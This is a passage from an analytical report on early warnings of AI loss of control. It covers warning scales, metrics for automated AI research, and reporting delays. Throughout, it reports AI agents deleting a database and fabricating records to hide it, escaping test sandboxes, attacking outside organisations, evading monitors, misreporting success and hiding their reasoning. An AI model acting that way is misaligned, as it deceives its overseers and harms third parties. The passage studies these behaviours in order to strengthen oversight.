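The scale may also be too coarse. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described a coding assistant that had deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely said that recovery was impossible. They matched this behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Because this happened in production, the world was already at Level 2 or higher before IST published the scale. If the correct rating was still Level 2 after hundreds of agents had jointly attacked a company, the scale did not reflect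 a large change.

### Agreement between raters

IST published no figures on whether analysts working separately would choose the same level, and accounts of the incidents suggest that many would not. IST treats the Anthropic incidents as clear cases of unauthorised resource acquisition. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model has the wrong goals. These descriptions are compatible, but an analyst who accepted Anthropic's might not count the incidents as indications of loss of control.

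The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two raters would get by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two analysts rate 50 incidents and agree on 35, or 70 percent. Each puts 10 percent of the incidents at Level 1, 60 percent at Level 2 and 30 percent at Level 3. They would agree by chance on 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 46 percent, so kappa is only 0.44. If clearer criteria raised agreement to 45 incidents, kappa would be 0.81. A weighted version of kappa would suit warning levels better, because it counts a disagreement between Levels 1 and 4 as worse than one between Levels 2 and 3.

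Several changes to the wording would probably help. The scale should specify whether a level describes a single incident or the state of the world over some period, since IST's current version mixes the two. It should define a production incident by who was affected, so that an attack on an unwilling third party counts even if the model was under evaluation. Each list of conditions should begin with "all of" or "any of", and terms such as "widespread" should be defined with numbers.

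Counting indicators also requires a rule against double counting. When an agent invents people to pressure a maintainer, one course of action counts as both deception and manipulation. A case can therefore reach three indicators with fewer than three separate courses of action.

A rewritten Level 3 might require at least three incidents within 12 months in which models from at least two developers acted against people or systems that had not agreed to take part. The same indicator would have to be present in at least two of the incidents. The 2026 incidents clearly meet this version. The numbers are arbitrary, but two analysts with the same reports would probably reach the same answer. IST could test this by giving a few dozen written cases to analysts working independently, then revise any criteria on which they disagree.

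Agreement between analysts on every case would show that their ratings were consistent, but the scale could still be unrelated to how close loss of control is.

### Validation without a single case

Checking whether the scale gives a useful warning is much harder, because full loss of control has never occurred. A long record without it can still provide some information about false alarms. Suppose an indicator stays silent through *n* independent rounds of monitoring in which the outcome was not on its way. If its false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability of that silence is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

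*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent quiet rounds | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 20 rounds without an alarm, the false-alarm rate could therefore still be almost one in seven. This upper limit assumes that the rounds are independent, but successive versions of one company's model are not. If the 20 rounds consisted of four similar versions of each of five models, they might provide little more evidence than five independent rounds, and the limit would be closer to 45 percent.

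The same record contains no information about the hit rate, because a monitor that was switched off would also stay silent for 20 rounds. Two indicators with identical records could therefore have very different hit rates. Suppose the prior probability of the outcome is 10 percent and the false-alarm rate is 14 percent. With a hit rate of 90 percent, a signal would raise the probability to 42 percent, and silence would lower it to 1.3 percent. With a hit rate of 14 percent, the probability would stay at 10 percent with or without a signal.

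IST's scale has been at Level 1 or above for as long as it has existed, so its record includes no quiet period. IST has not specified what its Level 2 rating predicts or by when, so no one can judge whether it is a false alarm. If the rating predicted loss of control within a year, people could judge it in August 2027. Without a time limit, supporters can always say the outcome is still coming.

### Substitutes for the missing cases

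One substitute is the near miss, in which events moved partway towards the outcome before something stopped them. The OpenAI case is useful because investigators can check which signals came first. The monitoring alert came first, so it counts as a hit, even though the staff misjudged it. A collection of such cases would give a rough hit rate for each indicator.

That hit rate would probably be too high, because it would count only the near misses that people detected. Suppose investigators find 10 near misses and an indicator gave warning of 8. If another 10 went unnoticed and the indicator missed them all, its true hit rate is 40 percent, not 80. Undetected cases are a real possibility, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The missing cases are likely to include the systems best at concealment. Verma (2026), who co-wrote the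 framework, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities.

Milder forms of loss of control are more common, so an indicator's hit rate can be estimated more precisely for them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Deviations are already frequent enough to study. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2 percent, or roughly 170 sessions of each kind.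 If an indicator gave warning of 80 percent of 170 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its hit rate would run from about 73 to 85 percent.

But this hit rate is for minor misbehaviour. A coding agent that overstates its success may have little in common with a system that can resist correction, so an indicator that works on the first could fail on the second. The estimate is most relevant if loss of control develops out of minor misbehaviour, as IST's working group expects when it describes a gradual loss of control.

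Public reports of misbehaviour are another source of mild cases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses real-world evidence because the behaviour researchers produce in tests may not occur outside them. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project that tracks such reports, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Some of that increase may come from publicity, since the Hugging Face attack made the news in mid-July and probably prompted people to report things they would otherwise have ignored.

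Researchers can also create positive cases by training models to misbehave. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which deceptive models kept their hidden behaviour through safety training, and sometimes became better at hiding it from evaluators. Because the researchers know which models are deceptive, they can measure an indicator's hit rate directly. If it flagged 40 out of 50 such models, its hit rate would be 80 percent, with an interval from 67 to 89 percent. The same experiment could measure the false-alarm rate if one team trained the models and mixed them with ordinary ones, and another applied the indicator without knowing which were which.

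The weakness of this method is that the researchers choose the flaw. An indicator may detect traces of the special training instead of the deception itself, and could then miss a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one, because an indicator that misses deception researchers planted is unlikely to find deception nobody knows about.

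Predictions recorded in advance avoid the problem of hindsight. The title of IST's August post implies that the incidents confirmed its expectations, but the February framework gave no dates or probabilities, and most of the behaviours it listed had already happened. A better test would be to publish the probability of specific events with each rating. For example, IST could have estimated in August a 60 percent chance that, within a year, an agent running with its normal safeguards would gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, would be 0.16 if this happened and 0.36 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25.

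Such forecasts could also help settle what caused the 2026 incidents. If the main cause was badly configured tests, incidents should become rare as companies restrict internet access and watch evaluations in real time. If it was models that pursue a task by any available means, incidents should continue in new forms, including in ordinary use. One forecast would prove little, but several dozen would show whether higher warning levels precede more serious incidents. The forecasts could not show whether the most serious incidents precede loss of control, so the top of the warning scale would still depend on an argument about how control is lost.

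## GovAI's fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research

One account of how people could lose control of AI begins with AI systems doing a growing share of AI research inside the companies that build them, while people check less of what goes into each new model. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, a group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed fourteen metrics to track how far this shift has gone.

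GovAI's researchers are most concerned about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Suppose a week of agents' work needs 20 hours of review and staff do 18, leaving a gap of 2 hours. If the agents' output triples and staff raise their reviewing to 30 hours, the work needs 60 hours of review and the gap grows to 30, even though staff are reviewing more than before.

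Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, a company can monitor them more closely than human staff would accept, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend that time on checking. But agents may make more mistakes than people do, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge needed to spot them. How much research AI does is therefore a poor indicator of whether oversight is keeping up, and Chan and colleagues propose measuring the two separately.

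### The fourteen metrics

The ratings in the table are Chan and colleagues' own. Sensitivity is how reluctant a company is likely to be to publish the figure.

| Group | Metric | What it tracks | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | High | Low |
| Experimental | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Moderate | Low to moderate |
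| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Misalignment tests | Tendency and ability to scheme, sabotage or cheat | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use | Self-reported use and productivity gains | High | Low |
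| Survey | AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researchers' time allocation | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on review | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI-produced work | Share of outputs with errors, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
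| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance | Whether fewer people do the work, and how unequal their output is | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Distribution of compute | Shares going to training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
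| Organisational | AI permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The two metrics with low sensitivity, test scores and staff surveys, are also easy to collect, so companies are likely to publish them first. The distribution of compute is nearly as easy to compile, because companies already track it to control costs, but publishing it would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively it does research.

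### Four metrics in detail

Scores on AI research tasks are a leading indicator, because a model has to be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. As with other automated tests, leaked questions and better scaffolds can also raise scores. Most existing tests cover software engineering rather than the choice of what to research.

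Anthropic also tried to test research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If *w* is the share of researchers' decisions that are poor, the model wins overall when

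0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) > 0.5

which requires *w* to be above 68 percent. The trend suggests that judgement is improving, but the result is a long way from showing that the model chooses better than researchers do.

Time allocation changes as automation happens or shortly afterwards, so it gives little lead time. Software would classify the activity on each researcher's screen, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each kind of work. A shift from writing code to directing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. New company priorities can also change how researchers spend their time, and the software would miss any thinking away from a screen.

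The share of time that people spend on review can stay constant while each hour of agents' work gets less review. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If each researcher spends two hours of an eight-hour day on review, each hour of agents' work gets just under 5 minutes (120 minutes for 24.8 hours of work). If agent use then doubles, each hour gets about 2.4 minutes, but the recorded share of researchers' time spent on review is still a quarter.

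The capital share is

compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

The capital share of research spending should rise as companies pay for agents instead of people, and finance departments already have the figures. But it is a lagging indicator, and many other things affect it. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 67 percent. Even if AI's part in the work stayed the same, the share would rise to 80 percent if the company doubled its compute spending to pay for bigger training runs, or fall to 50 percent if it bought the same amount of compute at half the price.

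Separating the compute used by internal agents from training compute would remove much of this ambiguity. OpenAI has published part of that breakdown. In August, its median researcher's agents used more than $600 of compute a day at customer prices, and those of the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The second figure suggests that the heaviest users' agents may already cost more than the researchers themselves, though OpenAI's own costs are probably below its list prices.

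The metric for defects in AI-produced work has the longest lag, because some errors are found only months after the work is in use. A company would take a random sample of outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record what review each one received, any errors in it, how serious they were and when they were found. This is one of the few metrics that measure the oversight gap directly, but a careless reader can mistake the direction of change.

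Suppose agents produce 1,000 code changes a month, 5 percent have defects, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the defective changes. Then output quadruples, the defect rate stays the same, and the overstretched reviewers catch only 40 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Defects | 50 | 200 |
| Caught in review, as a share of all changes | 4% | 2% |
| Missed in review, as a share of all changes | 1% | 3% |

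The share of work containing an undetected error has tripled, but a manager who saw only the defects caught in review would conclude that quality had doubled. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record when each defect was found and to compare outputs that had the same level of review. Even then, checks designed to find human mistakes may be worse at finding AI mistakes.

### Why the metrics need each other

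Chan and colleagues expect no single metric to track automation or its effects perfectly, and suggest reading the metrics together. Their example is a rise in AI's use in high-stakes decisions alongside a rise in defects. Using AI more in such decisions might be harmless if its work is becoming more reliable, and more defects might be a minor problem if AI does only routine work. When both rise, their effects multiply. If AI plays a decisive role in 10 major decisions a year and 5 percent of its analyses are seriously flawed, a company can expect to make one decision based on a flawed analysis every two years. With 40 decisions and a 10 percent rate, it can expect to make four a year, eight times as many.

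Both metrics are among the hardest to collect and the most sensitive to publish, so a company that reported only the easy metrics could miss this combination.

Combining metrics also helps with bottlenecks. Suppose AI does a share *s* of research work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/10)

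Raising automation from 0 to 10 percent speeds up research by only 1.1 times, while raising it from 90 to 100 percent increases the speed-up from 5.3 times to 10. The same ten-point change in the metric can therefore barely affect the pace of research or nearly double it, and the biggest jump comes when AI takes over the last thing people were doing. Headcount is also misleading, because people become more valuable while they are the bottleneck, so companies may hire more researchers until shortly before they need far fewer.

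### What companies have published

Three companies had published figures on research automation by late 2026. By early 2026, Google was already reporting the share of its new code that AI generates. Anthropic has since published a wider set of figures, and in September OpenAI made a disclosure that Fortune (2026) called unusually granular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects later figures from Anthropic and one from Google.

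| Company | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Median of 130 research staff estimated that AI raised their output about 4 times |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work, and at least "collaborates" on over 90% |
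| OpenAI | August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | More than half of agents' successes on 4- to 8-hour tasks needed human intervention |
| Google | 2026 | AI generated 75% of new code, which engineers then approved |

These figures leave little doubt that AI does much of the routine work. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Google said AI generated 50 percent of its code, so the share rose quickly. The figures are much weaker evidence of how fast research is progressing. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code. It expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below its staff's fourfold estimate. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than ever before, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly.

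The kind of work that people still do is a more specific sign. At OpenAI, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. This is only limited reassurance that people still do the planning, because deciding which experiment to run takes far fewer words than coding it. OpenAI also reports that questions in one of its main technical-support channels have declined and that one team has stopped holding help sessions, which suggests agents have removed a bottleneck. At Anthropic, code review by people has become a new bottleneck.

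Few of the published figures measure oversight. On the scale Anthropic uses, Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can approve work without understanding it. They consider OpenAI's intervention rate the closest available proxy for understanding, but a researcher may intervene only because the output looks wrong. A fall in interventions could mean that agents have improved or that people have stopped checking the output.

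### No agreed level for concern

Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value for any of these metrics that would trigger limits on automation. Anthropic does have a threshold for the eventual result of automation, which is AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. But nobody knows what share of AI-led work, or what defect rate, corresponds to that speedup.

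An earlier attempt shows why a threshold is hard to write. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI automates most of a company's research once giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers. This definition is clear, but no company will run the experiment, so staff would have to guess the answer. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools and did not intend them to trigger action. Making a threshold clearer may also make it less relevant. One AI researcher in a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people worry about.

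Bodkin and colleagues propose instead to test people's understanding directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they pause its development and any release that depends on it until they can. This sets a definite trigger without anyone having to decide how much automation is too much.

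If a tenth of all projects would fail an audit, the proposed pilot would need at least 22 audits to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure, since 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. The pilot would take three months and require about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. If everyone passed, it would be unclear whether the staff were well informed or the examination was too easy.

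### Why self-reported figures are hard to trust

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have the best view of their own research but also have conflicting reasons to be selective about what they share. Sarma and colleagues expect researchers at leading laboratories to emphasise AI's contribution, while Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Readers therefore can't be sure whether to adjust the companies' figures up or down.

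Two episodes with benchmarks show how an accurate figure can mislead when outsiders lack a fact they need to interpret it. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4, as noted earlier, came from a version it did not release. Neither episode shows that a company invented a score, and access to the FrontierMath answers doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. Such facts would be harder to discover for research automation, because the evidence is in internal logs that outsiders cannot inspect.

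Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every figure is correct. Suppose a company tracks fourteen independent metrics that have no underlying trend, so each is equally likely to rise or fall. The probability that at least three rise is over 99 percent, so a company that chooses which metrics to publish after seeing the results can nearly always report three increases. If it names three metrics in advance, the probability that all three rise is only one in eight. Reporting a fixed list of metrics on a fixed schedule would therefore make the same figures much stronger evidence, with almost no extra work.

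### Auditors, confidential reports and industry averages

An outside auditor can find errors that readers would miss. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. It found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence.

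*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

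The audit also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in emphasis. Its public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version given to METR put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

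Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it still needed the company's permission for access.

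The work needs only a small team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would occupy about a dozen specialists, but few people have the necessary skills, and the companies would have to give all of these specialists access to their secrets.

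Companies could report figures to governments confidentially when they won't publish them. Chan and colleagues recommend this for subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, the capital share and AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Officials could then ask about matters that a company leaves out of its own report. However, outside researchers couldn't check the officials' interpretation, and a leak could expose valuable secrets. METR's first Frontier Risk Report offers a partial solution. METR used confidential information and internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, then published its conclusions.

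Sarma and colleagues see disclosure as a collective action problem, since a company that discloses alone bears all the competitive and regulatory consequences. They suggest shared commitments or a trusted consortium. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Such a requirement would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing first.

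Publishing only an industry average would keep each company's figures private, but it can hide the company that matters most. If AI leads 20 percent of the research at two companies and 80 percent at a third, the average of 40 percent doesn't describe any of them. Publishing the highest figure as well would show that there is an outlier, but with so few leading companies, competitors could probably guess which one it was. An average is also meaningless unless all the companies define their terms the same way, and they don't yet agree on what counts as a defect or a human review.

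## The delay between what laboratories know and what outsiders see

Even an accurate figure from an AI company can be out of date by the time anyone outside sees it. A capability first exists in a model inside the company. The company then measures it and later discloses the result or releases the model, after which outsiders test the model and publish what they find. Misbehaviour goes through similar stages, except that the company has to detect it before it can tell anyone. Timing each stage separately is useful because a rule or tool that shortens one stage often doesn't shorten the others.

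### From internal model to outside assessment

| Model | Known to exist inside the company | Company's disclosure | Outsiders' published assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 (early version) | Early February (release) | 12 March | 40 to 70 days |
| OpenAI's internal research model | 26 June (in hacking tests) | 21 July | 26 August | 61 days |
| Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 15 July | 14 August | 5 November | 113 days |

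Opus 4.6 is the most ordinary case. An early version was already undergoing cybersecurity tests in January, and Anthropic's report on the model's potential for sabotage is dated 11 February. METR (2026) published its review of that report 29 days later.

OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so the public learned of it only because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of training for two experimental OpenAI models to 7 May and 11 June. The model behind the attack was probably the later one. If so, OpenAI was testing its hacking skills within 15 days of starting to train it. If it was the earlier one, OpenAI was doing so within 50 days. The first stage can therefore be short when a company tests a model during training. It is much longer for abilities checked only in full rounds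 of tests, which at Google have been three to six months apart.

The longest delay involved Anthropic's August risk report, which described the models the company had on 15 July and came out 30 days later. METR took another 83 days to publish its view that those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. If Anthropic's models improve at the same rate as public models, their time horizon doubled in those 113 days.

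Outsiders can study a model before its release. METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and designed the evaluation to cover models that might soon follow. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. In a 2026 study of four companies' internal models, METR concluded that agents used inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Tests of public models would have been poor evidence for this conclusion, which concerns how companies use their own systems.

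A company can also disclose a dangerous ability before release. By 14 August, OpenAI had said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. On 1 September, it said Astra had reached the critical threshold and would soon be widely available, though only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders had at least 18 days' notice, although they couldn't test the model.

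### How long misbehaviour stayed hidden

The incidents of 2026 left an unusually good record of dates.

| Incident | Occurred | Company detected it | Company told those affected | Public disclosure | Occurrence to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exploit a flaw to reach the internet | 26 May | About 26 May | Not applicable | 5 August | 71 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
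| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion quickly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

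The earlier signs would have been more useful as a warning, but they took much longer to become public. An OpenAI team noticed the activity in late May, and the public heard about it only at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI detected the problems almost immediately but misjudged what it had found. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, staff found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the flaw, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

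Late detection caused most of the delay at Anthropic. The company found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, and published them six days later. But it started looking only on 23 July, and the earliest of the three dated from April. Its search also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

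The false tip was far less serious. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay.

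These cases probably make the typical delay look shorter than it is, because incidents that nobody has found yet are missing from the table. Continuous monitoring should shorten the delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after the summer's incidents. It detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For behaviour the classifier recognises, detection now takes moments instead of months. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards are less dependable. In Anthropic's tests, such monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

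### The gap between internal and public models

In August, the gap at Anthropic seemed moderate. The company disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory models it routinely trains.

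By November the gap appeared to be much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and said some hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house and whether to train new ones at all.

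In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the gap exists. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed one model's pre-training to improve security.

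The sources were anonymous and gave no test scores, so outsiders cannot convert "far more powerful" into months of progress. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is some public evidence for their claim. But a research model can be far ahead in mathematics without being equally far ahead in everything else.

If companies keep their best models in-house, the last stage of the delay may never end. A trend based on public models, like the one from Kinniment and colleagues, would then show how fast companies release more capable models, which could be much slower than how fast they develop them.

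### What the delay does to a warning

Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months inside companies as well as in public, and that outsiders see a model *L* months after it first exists. The share of the current level that they see is

2^(−*L*/*d*)

| Delay | Share visible if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Share visible if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% |
| 3 months | 56% | 74% |
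| 6 months | 31% | 55% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |

With a six-month delay and the current doubling time, outsiders see models with about a third of the time horizon of the best internal ones. If the best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, the best internal models would be at about 86 hours. Internal models would then reach month-long tasks in 3.5 months, rather than the 9.5 months projected from the public trend. A government that needs nine months to respond would finish five and a half months after internal models reached that level.

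The six-month delay is an illustration. The delay in the three cases above was about one and a half to four months, which would let outsiders see between half and three-quarters of the current level. But outside reviewers had unusually good access in those cases, and models that no outsider has examined could easily be further ahead.

The calculation also assumes that internal progress follows the public trend, which nobody outside can confirm. If companies use their best models to speed up their own research, internal progress may be faster. With an internal doubling time of 2.5 months, a six-month delay would mean that outsiders see only about 19 percent of the current internal level. If companies slow their training for safety reasons, the gap should narrow.

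A constant delay makes outsiders' projected dates too late but leaves their estimate of the growth rate correct. A growing delay can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose internal ability doubles every 3.6 months, and the delay lengthens from three months to six over a year. Public models will then advance by only nine months' worth of progress in twelve months, so their ability will appear to double every 4.8 months. An outsider could conclude that progress was slowing when companies were only taking longer to release their models.

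### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU all ask for information about internal use and incidents. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
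| New York RAISE Act | Private periodic reports | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Description of internal use in the report on each model, normally due by the time the model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

California's quarterly summaries shorten the delay between measurement and disclosure, and they can cover a model that the company never releases. A model that goes into internal use just after one summary could still go unreported for three months, by which time ability would have grown about 1.8-fold. The summaries go to officials, so the public waits as long as before. The EU's description of internal use arrives too late to give much warning before a model's release, and may never arrive for a model that stays in-house. The EU does more for outside testing, since its Code calls for independent evaluators to examine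 many models before they go on the market, with some exceptions.

The content of these reports may matter more than their timing. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies must disclose about internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also points out that the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is blurred. A company could call a model a research prototype while its staff rely on it every day.

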